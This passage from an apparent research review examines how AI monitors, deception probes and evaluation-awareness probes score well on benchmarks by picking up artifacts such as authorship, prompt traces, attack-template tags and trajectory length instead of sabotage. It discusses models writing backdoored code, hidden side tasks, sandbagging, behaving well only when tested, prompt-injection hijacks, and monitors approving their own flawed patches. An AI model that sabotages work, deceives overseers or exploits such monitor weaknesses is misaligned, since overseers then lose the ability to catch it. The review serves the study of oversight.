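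The classifier had learned something that backdoored programs from several sources share and that human competition code lacks, not just the style of one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all 172 backdoored test programs with extended thinking on. The training programs included some from the same model without extended thinking, but none with it. In a separate test, Debsarkar and Nahata trained the classifier on backdoors from known sources and tested it on those from the unidentified source, pairing each with an honest solution to the same problem. The classifier scored the backdoored program higher in 96.9% of the pairs.

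The classifier could still have been detecting the sabotage, so Debsarkar and Nahata also tested it on attempted backdoors that never give a wrong answer. It scored the attempted backdoor higher in 87.9% of these pairs, compared with 93.5% when the backdoor worked. Most of its success therefore doesn't depend on the sabotage working. It may still depend partly on the attempt, since a failed backdoor can contain the same extra condition as a successful one.

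The words most strongly associated with a backdoor, such as "if", are ambiguous too, because authors differ in how often they write conditions. In Ghaleb's data, conditional statements were one of the features that distinguished Claude Code from other agents. A high count of "if" can therefore indicate a backdoor, a particular author, or both.

Other cues have no plausible link to sabotage. Some of the models put spaces around operators where the human programmers had not. Before Debsarkar and Nahata removed comments, a comment sign appeared in 68.5% of backdoored programs and 17.6% of honest ones. Afterwards, it appeared in fewer than 1% of each. Of the 1,209 honest programs in the training set, 23 still had a line that named their author, compared with 2 of the backdoored ones. Such lines can directly reveal a program's origin, but they are too rare to explain the classifier's score.

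The strength of the cue varies with the model that wrote the backdoors. Debsarkar and Nahata fitted the classifier to 1,444 pairs and compared each model's backdoored programs with the same human solutions. The AUROC was 0.748 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.773 for o1-mini, 0.854 for GPT-4o, 0.931 for o3-mini and 0.958 for the unidentified source. The GPT-3.5 Turbo figure is based on only 24 programs (95% interval 0.626 to 0.851), but the intervals for o1-mini (132 programs) and o3-mini (401 programs) are far apart.

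Some of this spread may have other causes, because each model wrote backdoors for different problems and the classifier had more examples from some models than from others. Whatever the cause, the floor depends on which models supplied the positives. Replacing one attacking model with another may make a benchmark easier or harder for a classifier that can't detect sabotage, even if the honest programs stay the same.

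### Swapping one class at a time

To separate the effect of authorship from that of the backdoors, Debsarkar and Nahata had Claude Sonnet 5 write its own honest solution and its own backdoored solution to the same problems. They then combined the old and new programs in all four possible ways and fitted the word-count classifier afresh to each combination. On the 99 problems for which Sonnet 5 had produced a backdoor that worked by the dataset's own definition, the AUROCs were:

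| | Backdoored programs by older models | Backdoored programs by Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest programs by people** | 0.789 | 0.953 |
| **Honest programs by Sonnet 5** | 0.905 | 0.749 |

Whether Sonnet 5's honest code improves the benchmark depends on who wrote the backdoors. In the left-hand column, where the backdoored programs are the same in both rows, replacing the human solutions with Sonnet 5's raised the floor from 0.789 to 0.905. In the right-hand column, the same replacement lowered the floor from 0.953 to 0.749.

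A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 20% of programs by people, 50% of programs by older models and 90% of programs by Sonnet 5, whether or not they contain a backdoor. A classifier that uses only this phrase learns from the labels which class contains it more often, so its AUROC is ½ plus half the gap between the classes, in whichever direction the gap runs. The four combinations then give:

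| | Positives by older models | Positives by Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Negatives by people** | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| **Negatives by Sonnet 5** | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The four values are in the same order as in the real data. In the original set, the authors' habits differ by 30 percentage points. Replacing only the positives widens this gap to 70 points, replacing only the negatives reverses it to 40 points, and replacing both closes it. Replacing the author of one class makes the test worse whenever the new author's habits differ more from those of the other class's author than the old author's did.

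Either one-sided change would be natural for a benchmark's maintainers to make. They might add attacks by the newest model to an existing set of honest human solutions, which gives the combination with a floor of 0.953. Or they might notice that the honest solutions are the only programs written by people and ask a model to rewrite them, so that every program is machine-written.

Debsarkar and Nahata tried the second change with another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. They had it write new honest solutions to 668 problems and kept the older models' backdoored programs. Having language models write both classes didn't lower the floor, which rose from 0.874 to 0.961. But the AUROC of program length fell to 0.490, about chance, so someone who had checked only length would have concluded that the rewrite had succeeded.

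Debsarkar and Nahata found the same pattern when they made the swap on larger sets of problems, using one attempted backdoor per problem whether or not it worked. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Who wrote the honest / backdoored programs | Sonnet 5, 623 problems | Haiku 4.5, 611 problems |
|---|---|---|
| People / older models | 0.865 | 0.856 |
| People / new model | 0.981 | 0.973 |
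| New model / older models | 0.956 | 0.966 |
| New model / new model | 0.750 | 0.534 |

Only 14 of Sonnet 5's 623 attempted backdoors and 2 of Haiku 4.5's 611 worked, so the AUROCs of 0.981 and 0.973 come from test sets in which almost none of the "backdoored" programs contained a working backdoor. When Haiku 4.5 wrote both classes, the classifier could hardly separate them, so its near-perfect score against human code came almost entirely from the difference in authors.

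Debsarkar and Nahata decided in advance how they would interpret these results. If human code paired with the new model's backdoors scored close to the original pairs, they would attribute the rebuilt set's lower floor to its having a single author. If it scored close to the rebuilt pairs, they would attribute the lower floor to the new backdoors themselves. The score was above both, which points to authorship even more strongly than the first outcome would have.

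The evidence is weaker for the 99 problems with working backdoors. The original pairs also have different authors, yet their floor of 0.789 is only slightly above the 0.749 for pairs written by Sonnet 5 alone. With Sonnet 5 as the only author, the classifier kept 86% of its advantage over chance, and the uncertainty interval includes 100%. The difference may be small because the original backdoors come from ten sources, whose varied habits are harder to recognise as a group than those of a single model. Having one author also doesn't guarantee a low floor. Part of the classifier's remaining advantage on Sonnet 5's programs comes from the wording of the request for a backdoor, and using matching prompts for the two classes lowers the floor further.

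Debsarkar and Nahata recommend routinely running the class swap on other benchmarks. If the floor moves when only the negatives change, it must depend partly on where the negatives came from. The swap does not show that any particular monitor uses authorship, and their own prompted monitor responded mainly to the backdoors.

### A detector that learned to recognise the author

Research on fake news provides direct evidence about detectors trained on such data. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on real news written by people and on fake news, half of it written by people and half by ChatGPT. In this mixture, a rule that flags everything by ChatGPT would have an AUROC of 0.75, since a = 0.5 and b = 0.

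On celebrity news, the ten detectors caught between 97.9% and 99.9% of ChatGPT's fake articles but only 56% to 78% of those written by humans. To test whether ChatGPT's fake stories were just easier to spot, Su and colleagues had it paraphrase genuine news, which changes the style but leaves the story true. The detectors did much worse on the paraphrases than on the original articles, because they tended to label anything in ChatGPT's style as fake.

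The bias persisted even though Su and colleagues had tried to make ChatGPT's fakes resemble the human ones by giving it the title and description of an existing fake article. This raised the similarity between the two sets from 1.2% to 71.8% on a standard measure for comparing collections of text. The bias did fall when they added paraphrased true articles to the training data, so that ChatGPT's style appeared in both classes.

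A monitor that only separates human-written code from AI-written code would be of little use on a real AI agent. The agent writes both its honest work and its sabotage, so the monitor would flag nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on the threshold. An authorship cue can therefore give an AUROC of 0.95 on a benchmark without helping to detect sabotage in deployment.

### When the monitor is itself the author

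An evaluation can also mislead when authorship doesn't reveal the labels, if the monitor is tested on work by other authors but will have to judge its own work in deployment. Developers already use models this way, for instance when a coding agent reviews its own change before submitting it.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate whether the patches were correct. The project's own tests determined which patches were correct. The ratings separated correct from incorrect patches with an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch arrived in a new conversation as part of the user's message. The AUROC was 0.92 when the model had written the patch earlier in the same conversation and the user then asked for a rating, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. It fell because the ratings of incorrect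 patches rose more than those of correct ones.

The drop appeared only when the judge had written the patch itself. When Khullar and colleagues placed another model's patch in the conversation as if the judge had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Telling the judge in a new conversation that a patch was its own typically changed average scores by less than half a point out of ten. Giving the judge more room to reason did not consistently help.

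The effect also occurred with harmful code. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch with security flaws if the patch was its own earlier output.

This is not an artifact in the sense used so far, because the same model wrote both the correct and the incorrect patches, so authorship could not predict the label. The problem is the choice of test cases. A developer who tests a self-reviewing monitor on a fixed collection of other authors' work would measure 0.99 and then deploy a monitor that scores 0.89 or 0.92 on its own work.

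The main text of *Self-Attribution Bias* gives Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but a caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the 0.99 for another model's patch comes from a different judge, and some of the gap could reflect the judges' abilities. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 on a model's own patches would not be affected, because the judge and author are the same model throughout. The tasks were also short and simple, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

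Developers can avoid most of this drop by copying the work into a new conversation before asking for a judgement. This does not remove self-preference, a related bias in which a model favours its own output over the alternatives. Earlier work cited by Khullar and colleagues attributes this bias to familiarity, since models give higher ratings to text they find predictable. A prompted monitor could therefore respond to authorship even without training on the benchmark's labels. If the monitor's underlying model had written only the honest cases, the monitor would rate them as less suspicious for a reason unrelated to honesty. Debsarkar and Nahata suspect that their Sonnet 5 monitor may slightly favour Sonnet 5's honest code over human code in this way.

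## Traces left by the instruction to misbehave

Even if one model writes both the positives and the negatives, it usually needs different instructions for each. A developer who wants a sabotaged program generally has to ask for one, and the request can change the output's layout, vocabulary or tone as well as its honesty. If only the positives come from such a request, these side effects are artifacts.

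A model may or may not have an instruction to misbehave, and it may or may not misbehave, so there are four kinds of case:

| | Model misbehaves | Model does not misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructed to misbehave** | The usual positives | Attempts that failed or have not yet begun |
| **Not instructed to misbehave** | Natural misbehaviour | The usual negatives |

Many test sets contain only positives in which the model was instructed to misbehave and did, and negatives in which it was not instructed to and did not. On such a set, a monitor that detects only the instruction gives the same answers as one that detects only the misbehaviour, and both have an AUROC of 1. They give opposite answers when the model tries to misbehave as instructed but fails, and when it misbehaves without being instructed to. The monitor that detects the instruction flags every failed attempt and misses all the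 uninstructed misbehaviour.

### One model, two prompts

When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both the honest and the backdoored programs for Debsarkar and Nahata, their word-count classifier still had an AUROC of 0.750 on 623 problems. The two requests differed in more than the backdoor. Debsarkar and Nahata asked for each honest program in a single block of code. For a backdoored one, they mentioned a study of automated code review, required the program to pass the public tests, and asked for a second block containing the input that triggers the flaw.

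Sonnet 5 laid out its programs differently in response to the instruction to misbehave. It defined a `main` function in 67% of the backdoored programs and 38.5% of the honest ones. Flagging every program with a `main` function would give an AUROC of about 0.64, even though having one has nothing to do with sabotage.

Debsarkar and Nahata then regenerated the honest programs using the backdoor prompt without its request for a flaw, and kept the existing backdoored programs. This technique, called prompt matching, lowered the floor to 0.641. The remaining share of the classifier's original advantage over chance (ρ) fell from 0.69 to 0.39.

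They also measured the effect of the prompt with no sabotage in either group. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.600 at telling which of the two prompts had produced each of Sonnet 5's correct, honest programs.

The classifier's score depended little on whether the backdoors worked. On the problems where Sonnet 5 had produced a working backdoor, replacing the working backdoors with failed attempts lowered the floor only from 0.751 to 0.745. The score also depended little on the parts of a program that usually make up a trigger. Hiding all numbers, or all comparison operators, changed the floor on the 623 problems by at most 0.002, while hiding the names of variables and functions lowered it to 0.699.

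Prompt matching helped less when all the backdoors worked, lowering the floor from 0.749 to 0.693. The matched set had only 96 problems, and the 95% interval for the 0.693 figure is 0.646 to 0.745, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Claude Haiku 4.5 left almost no trace of the prompt. The floor for its programs was 0.534 before prompt matching and 0.539 after, and its honest programs under the two prompts were indistinguishable (0.492). None of its programs defined a main function, and all of them read input in the same way. Almost none of its attempted backdoors worked, but the same was true of Sonnet 5's, so weak attacks probably don't explain the difference between the models. A developer therefore can't predict the size of the trace from the prompts alone and has to measure it for each model.

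Prompt matching is also limited because one of the two prompts must still request a flaw. That request might make the model write more cautiously even in parts of the program unrelated to the flaw. Some of the remaining 0.141 above chance could come from such habits, and some from the attempted backdoor itself.

### A tag from the attack template

An attacker can also instruct an agent to misbehave. In AgentDojo-Traj, the set of agent steps derived from AgentDojo, the INFORMATION tag marks the text the attacker planted.

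Flagging every step with the tag in its history catches all the unsafe steps and wrongly flags 37.0% of the safe ones, for an AUROC of 0.815. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tried a stricter rule that also requires the tool's name to begin with one of eleven verbs, such as "send" or "delete". That rule catches 97.2% of the unsafe steps and wrongly flags about 18% of the safe ones. Neither rule checks the content of the planted text or whether the agent is following it.

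The label describes only the agent's current action, so in the 321 safe steps with the tag, the agent had read a planted instruction but was not doing anything unsafe at that point. The dataset has no natural misbehaviour in the sense of the table above, since every unsafe step follows a planted instruction.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger argue that the tag's correlation with the label is "not obviously spurious", because the tag marks text from an untrusted source. They are partly right, since a monitor should take untrusted text into account.

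But the tag reveals more than the text's source, because it marks only text that an attacker planted and not the great deal of harmless outside text that agents also read. Real attackers have no reason to label their instructions this way. The tag is therefore an artifact of data generation, although the planted instruction itself is evidence that a monitor can use.

One simple check is to score a monitor on only the 673 steps that have the tag. Since all of these steps have it, the tag can't help the monitor distinguish an agent that is following the planted instruction from one that isn't.

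### Probes and instructions that are no longer in the transcript

A probe can still detect the instruction to misbehave after it is deleted from the transcript, because the probe reads activations that the model computed with the instruction in its context.

Kumar (2026) studied this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, using four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for honest answers and once under one that asked for false answers. Kumar trained linear probes, whose score is a weighted sum of activations, on the last token of each answer. The best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

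A word-count classifier that saw only the text scored between about 0.48 and 0.56. Kumar suggests that larger models encode deception in ways more distinct from surface features of the text. A simpler explanation is that the activations contain information about the system prompt that is mostly missing from the answers. A low score from a text-only classifier therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe's test set is free of artifacts.

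The models did not always obey. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. Kumar scored these separately from the examples in which the model had lied:

| Model | AUROC when the model lied | AUROC when it answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

So the probes detected that the model was working under a deceptive prompt, whether or not the answer was deceptive. Kumar notes that this could still be useful, since a model that tries to lie and fails may have the same intention as one that succeeds. Both groups score above nearly all the honest answers, but the probes might still rank the lies higher than the other group. Testing that would require comparing the two groups directly.

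The probes did not transfer well to other kinds of deception either. When Kumar tested them on MASK, a benchmark in which a model's statement contradicts its own apparent belief, the AUROC was between 0.147 and 0.753. A score of 0.147 means the probe usually ranked the honest case as more deceptive. The transfer may be poor because each dataset's prompts leave their own traces. Kumar attributes it to different kinds of deception occupying different regions of the activations. The two explanations are hard to separate when each kind of deception comes from different prompts.

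Kumar also asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate speech, slang and sarcasm, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4B model and to 0.485, about chance, for the 27B model. Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. They scored 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model.

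Training on varied styles helps, but it accounts for only about 0.06 of the rise from 0.485 to 0.983. Most of the rise came from changing the layer the probe reads. The 27B probe that fell to chance read layer 27 of the model, while the improved probe read layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four unseen styles.

The extra styles also don't show what the probe detects, because the positive examples in every style still came from a prompt that asked for deception. A probe could learn to recognise such a prompt regardless of style. Kumar considers this more likely than the probe having learned to recognise deception itself, but the data don't rule out either explanation.

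### False statements that deceive nobody

Another way to test a deception probe is to have a model say false things without trying to fool anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama-3.3-70B, one using facts that the model completed under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other using scenes in which the model played a character with a reason to lie.

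All the new cases were honest, so every flag was a false positive. In some, the model gave false answers openly, for example sarcastically or in a game of "wrong answers only". In others, it answered as a character with limited knowledge, such as a medieval peasant. In a third group, it took a lie that somebody else had written and recited it as an actor, paraphrased it or translated it into Spanish.

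| Honest case | False-positive rate of the two probes |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% |
| Alien visitor, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% |
| Medieval peasant | 4% and 96% |

The probe trained on role-play produced the 96% and had the higher false-positive rate on every test. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes were responding to role-play, incorrect information or the topic of deception rather than to an intention to deceive.

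The results also show that a false sentence is not enough to trigger the probes. Recital, paraphrase and translation all reuse lies from the same source, yet only recital had a high false-positive rate. In the published recital example, the system prompt gives the model the role of a student with a fabricated excuse. In the paraphrase and translation examples, the model is a writing assistant or a translator. The probes may therefore have responded to the assigned role. Other explanations are possible. For example, a paraphrase often comes with harmless introductory text, which dilutes the average score.

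The low rate for the alien visitor is not strong evidence in the probes' favour, because some of its answers may have contained nothing false. In the published example, the alien correctly identifies Russia as the largest country on Earth.

Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other probes, training data or models. They also tested the probes on different tokens from those used in training. The probe trained on facts learned from incomplete statements, but they averaged its score over whole responses. Even so, the false-positive rates are high enough to show that a good AUROC on instructed lies doesn't establish that a probe can tell a lie from a joke.

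### Recognising a test by its format

Researchers also build probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is in a test or in ordinary use. This ability could let a model behave well only when tested, though it is not itself misbehaviour. The training data for these probes have a similar flaw. Test prompts tend to come from benchmarks and ordinary prompts from chat logs, so a probe can separate the two groups by recognising the layout of a multiple-choice question.

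*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied the purpose and format of prompts separately. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the user requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. A language model rewrote suitable user requests as benchmark questions. The free-format tests used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark.

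The standard probe was trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, and a second probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test, using activations from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompt | Standard training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
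| Dialogue line from a benchmark, free format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request, free format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions tracked the format almost perfectly, even though Devbunova had matched the two training groups for length. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect because the probe had learned to recognise the template.

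In an early version of the rewritten prompts, the rewriting model had sometimes filled in an answer. This mistake in the control hid part of the problem, because the probe classified only 55–70% of those prompts as tests, compared with 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference between testing and ordinary use. That is less certain, because both groups of user requests came from ShareGPT and neither group of tests did, so the probe could have learned to recognise text or topics typical of ShareGPT. The opening line of a dialogue is also a doubtful example of a test, since it may contain nothing that indicates one. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are only stand-ins and that the study covers one model and one type of probe.

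In an earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B and evaluated it on test and deployment prompts. The probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random probes.

The training method was also less vulnerable to format cues. In the published example, both cases contain the same question about whether the model is being evaluated, and only the answer differs. Such pairs have the same format, so the probe could not have learned from them to associate benchmark formatting with tests.

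The probe scored higher than length and a character count, but format could still explain its score. A word-count classifier trained on the same test data could have scored much higher than either cue, as one did on the backdoored programs. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure, and that it responded to real users' mathematical questions as if they were tests. They also chose the best of 80 layers using the same data they used to report the 0.816, so that figure is probably somewhat too high.

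Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) also used closely matched training pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Each of their 16 pairs contrasts a model talking to a real user with one talking to an AI evaluator. On six models, the resulting probes had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but they scored below chance at some layers of the Olmo models. The test prompts, however, came from different sources. The real conversations were from WildChat and the others were from MASK.

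Matched training pairs prevent a probe from learning an artifact from its labels, but the artifact can still affect the probe's score on an unmatched test set. The model may already associate a benchmark's format with being tested, and a probe that picks up this association will score well on such a set. Heidari and colleagues therefore show only that the models' activations separate these two sources, not that the models represent being tested.

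### Probes that transferred to agent transcripts

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that probes can do more than recognise a prompt. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in which the positive examples end with a statement the model should know is false.

About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing example. For instance, a user might ask "Did you answer accurately?" after an honest or a deceptive answer, and the assistant then replies truthfully or falsely. All four combinations occur, so a deceptive first answer does not determine the label, because the assistant may then admit the deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used equal numbers of positives and negatives, and controlled for length and the number of messages. Where a model had written the lies itself, they added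 transcripts from other sources so that a probe couldn't rely on recognising the model's own text.

The probes were tested on agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two benchmarks in which some agents are also instructed to carry out a hidden side task. The positives were all the steps from the agent's first action on the side task onwards. The negatives were every step of the honest runs and the earlier steps of the side-task runs. In those earlier steps, the agent had the instruction but had not yet acted on it, so a probe that responded only to the instruction would have wrongly flagged them.

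After each tool call, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe once with "No" supplied as the answer and once with "Yes", and used the difference between the two scores. A trace of the instruction that raises both scores equally cancels out.

| Benchmark | Best probe | Best text monitor without the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
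| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Artifacts of the training data can't easily explain these AUROCs, since the same artifacts would have to occur in the agents' transcripts. The test sets could still contain artifacts of their own. Many of the negatives come from the honest runs, which differ from the positives in the instruction as well as the behaviour. Computing the AUROC only within the side-task runs would remove that difference, but the positives would still always come later than the negatives.

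The wording of the question may also help monitors score well. On BashArena, the researchers asked whether the agent had acted "towards a hidden side task" because less specific questions produced false positives in long runs. An agent that misbehaves on its own initiative would have no assigned side task, so the result may not carry over to natural misbehaviour.

In a separate experiment with no instruction to lie, Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had acquired in training. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995. A text monitor could not do this, because the same denial is true for one model and false for the other. The probe might have picked up other differences in activations caused by the models' training, but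 probes could also distinguish a model's real goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

### Prompted and natural misbehaviour

A more direct test of whether a monitor depends on the instruction is to score it on misbehaviour that nobody requested. METR's MALT dataset contains both natural and prompted examples of agents undermining evaluations, for instance by exploiting how a task is scored or deliberately performing badly.

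Researchers who have both prompted and natural cases of misbehaviour can choose a threshold at which the monitor flags, say, 5% of ordinary runs, then calculate its catch rate separately for each kind. If it caught 95% of the prompted cases and 60% of the natural ones, the 95% would be a poor guide to its performance in deployment. Xu and Gao's word-count classifier had a gap of this kind between injected and natural errors.

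Such a gap could arise because the monitor relies on traces of the instruction, but also because the natural cases are subtler or come from different tasks or models. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the same type of misbehaviour by the same model on the same tasks, with and without the instruction.

Natural cases of misbehaviour are hard to find, and cases of deception are also hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack the examples they need to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label a transcript as strategically deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

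Misleading behaviour can be a conditioned response. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door because this usually gets it into the garden. The dog misleads its owner without necessarily having any idea of what the owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be responding to the name. Researchers cannot tell the difference from a single transcript. They have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model were following a plan.

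Role-play is a second obstacle. Language models usually act as honest assistants, so researchers often put them in a fictional scene that encourages lying. The model may then be trying to deceive someone, or it may be treating the scene as a request to play a character. The third obstacle is that a prompt can change what a model believes. If a model gives opposite answers under two prompts, each answer may be honest in its own context.

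Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems:

| Workaround | Their view |
|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes false, without asking about intent | Avoids part of the problem, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Sound for current models, but possibly not a complete solution in future |
| Train models to be deceptive | Promising, but motives and beliefs are just as hard to establish |
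| Collect deception that occurs in ordinary use | Potentially useful, but with drawbacks of its own |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise | A separate reason for optimism that doesn't answer their criticisms |

They expect each of these to help somewhat but none to be enough alone. FIBS combines several of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately train on known falsehoods, so they don't claim to detect misleading statements that are true. They establish what the model believes from evidence in the transcript, from its answers when it has no incentive to lie, or from its training. Their results on agents are a good reason to take the fifth workaround seriously. But the agents in those tests were still following instructions to carry out a side task, so it's unclear whether they were strategically deceiving anyone.

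The argument applies most strongly to detectors meant to recognise an intention, and much less to monitors for backdoored code. Researchers can run a program and check whether it gives a wrong answer on a valid input, whatever the model intended, so prompted examples of sabotage can be labelled correctly. But researchers can't tell from these examples whether a model that sabotaged its work for its own reasons would write similar code.

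## Length, tool calls and the shape of a trajectory

Even when one model writes both classes from nearly identical prompts, the positives and negatives can differ in how much work they contain. A classifier can measure the length of an agent's run (often called a trajectory) in characters, its number of actions, its average command length and its list of tools without checking what the agent did. But a hidden extra task also takes extra work, so these cues are harder to dismiss as artifacts than an author's habits or an attack template's tag.

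### Short commands and few actions

Demirkiran and Ernstberger studied 932 public records from LinuxArena. The same run often appeared several times because different monitors had scored it. Removing the duplicates left 576 runs with shell commands: 176 attacks and 400 honest runs. They then ranked the runs by average command length in characters, treating shorter commands as more suspicious, and got an AUROC of 0.910 (95% interval 0.873 to 0.941).

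Differences between agent models don't explain the result, because command length had an AUROC of 0.943 on runs by Claude Haiku alone. A classifier that counts short strings of characters scored 0.955 on those runs, which was not reliably better. On all 576 runs, that classifier scored 0.934 when tested on software environments absent from its training data, and at least 0.900 in each of the ten environments.

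The number of actions was an even stronger cue, scoring 0.947 in the subset of 270 runs where command length scored 0.905. The 74 attacks available for this comparison averaged about 12 actions each (891 in total), while the 200 honest runs averaged about 62 (12,494 in total). People wrote these attacks and Claude Opus produced the honest runs, so authorship may explain part of the gap. Extra work on a covert task cannot explain it, since that would make the attacks longer.

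In the same subset, a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor caught 42.9% of the attacks with its threshold set to flag 1% of the honest runs. Command length alone, measured in characters, caught 22.9%, about half as many. Both figures are imprecise because 1% of the 200 honest runs is only two runs.

Debsarkar and Nahata tested character count in five other agent settings, using one person's repackaging of data from ControlArena, a collection of tests for AI monitoring. The same three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5) had written the transcripts in both classes. Comparing only transcripts for the same main task, they found AUROCs ranging from 0.504 in a command-line setting to 0.802 in one based on AgentDojo. The 0.504 was at chance, but the other four scores were well above what shuffled labels produced.

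The comparison is within tasks, so the choice of task can't explain the differences. Authorship is also unlikely to explain them, because the authors are shared. The extra work of an attack could explain them, as could the instruction to attack. Debsarkar and Nahata report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC because the direction of the difference can vary between tasks, so their figures don't show whether the attacks were longer or shorter.

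Length can also affect a monitor's performance indirectly. Many monitors score each action separately and use the highest score for the whole run. Suppose such a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each innocent action, independently of the others. It flags 11% of innocent runs with 12 actions (1 − 0.99¹²) and 46% of those with 62 (1 − 0.99⁶²). If the positives in a test set had 62 actions and the negatives 12, this monitor would have an AUROC of about 0.67 from its false alarms alone. In LinuxArena the honest runs are the long ones, so the effect works against the monitor.

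### Tools that occur with only one label

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's lookup table flagged steps in AgentDojo-Traj by tool name alone and reached an F1 of 0.901. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), who built the dataset in *ToolSafe*, explain that its attacks use ordinary tools, such as the one for sending email, with harmful arguments. A tool's name should therefore reveal much less than that score implies. But 40 of the 51 tool names occur with only one label, and these names cover 776 of the 1,220 steps. The attacks presumably use a narrow range of tools, since AgentDojo has only 27 attack goals, compared with 97 user tasks.

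The table's F1 is higher than that of any of the eight monitors Mou and colleagues tested on these steps. Their own TS-Guard, a model trained to judge tool calls before an agent makes them, scored highest of the eight, at 0.862. The table had an unfair advantage because it learned from labelled steps in the same domains, whereas TS-Guard's training data did not include AgentDojo.

With a whole domain held out, the table's F1 was only 0.495. For every tool name it had not seen before, it guessed "safe", the most common label in its training data. Its decisions were:

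| Tool name | Unsafe steps flagged | Unsafe steps missed | Safe steps flagged | Safe steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in another domain | 137 | 6 | 64 | 4 |
| New | 0 | 209 | 0 | 800 |

The table also failed on the tool names it contained. It flagged almost all steps with those names, whether or not they were unsafe, for a balanced accuracy of 0.508. Flagging every step in the dataset would give an F1 of 0.448, not far below the table's 0.495. The table recorded which tools the attacks used in particular domains, which was almost no help in predicting whether a call to the same tool was unsafe in other domains.

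Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested whether TS-Guard judges steps in the same way, using AgentHarm-Traj, a similar dataset in which the harm comes from the user's request. They found 16 groups of steps with the same tool and arguments but different labels. TS-Guard's average score was 0.922 for the unsafe steps and 0.413 for the safe ones. The unsafe steps had the higher average in 11 groups, and the other five were ties. TS-Guard must therefore have used something besides the tool call, although the comparison doesn't show which part of the context it used.

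### An average over easy and hard attacks

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, had a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, write 12,536 short agent transcripts. In the positives, the agent reads a planted instruction and takes at least one action for the attacker. Their surface baseline is a logistic regression on six features:

- the number of steps
- the number of message recipients outside the user's known contacts and their organisations
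- whether there is any such recipient
- whether the agent uses an outside web address
- the number of calls to tools with names containing a verb such as "send" or "delete"
- the number of suspicious keywords

The baseline had an AUROC of 0.734. At its standard threshold it caught 55.4% of the attacks, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of attack:

| Kind of transcript | Number in test set | Share flagged |
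|---|---|---|
| Full hijack: every step after the planted instruction serves the attacker | 466 | 88.0% |
| Delayed execution: one harmful step between ordinary ones | 134 | 23.1% |
| Partial hijack: one or two harmful steps, then the agent recovers | 231 | 8.2% |
| All negatives | 1,050 | 12.5% |

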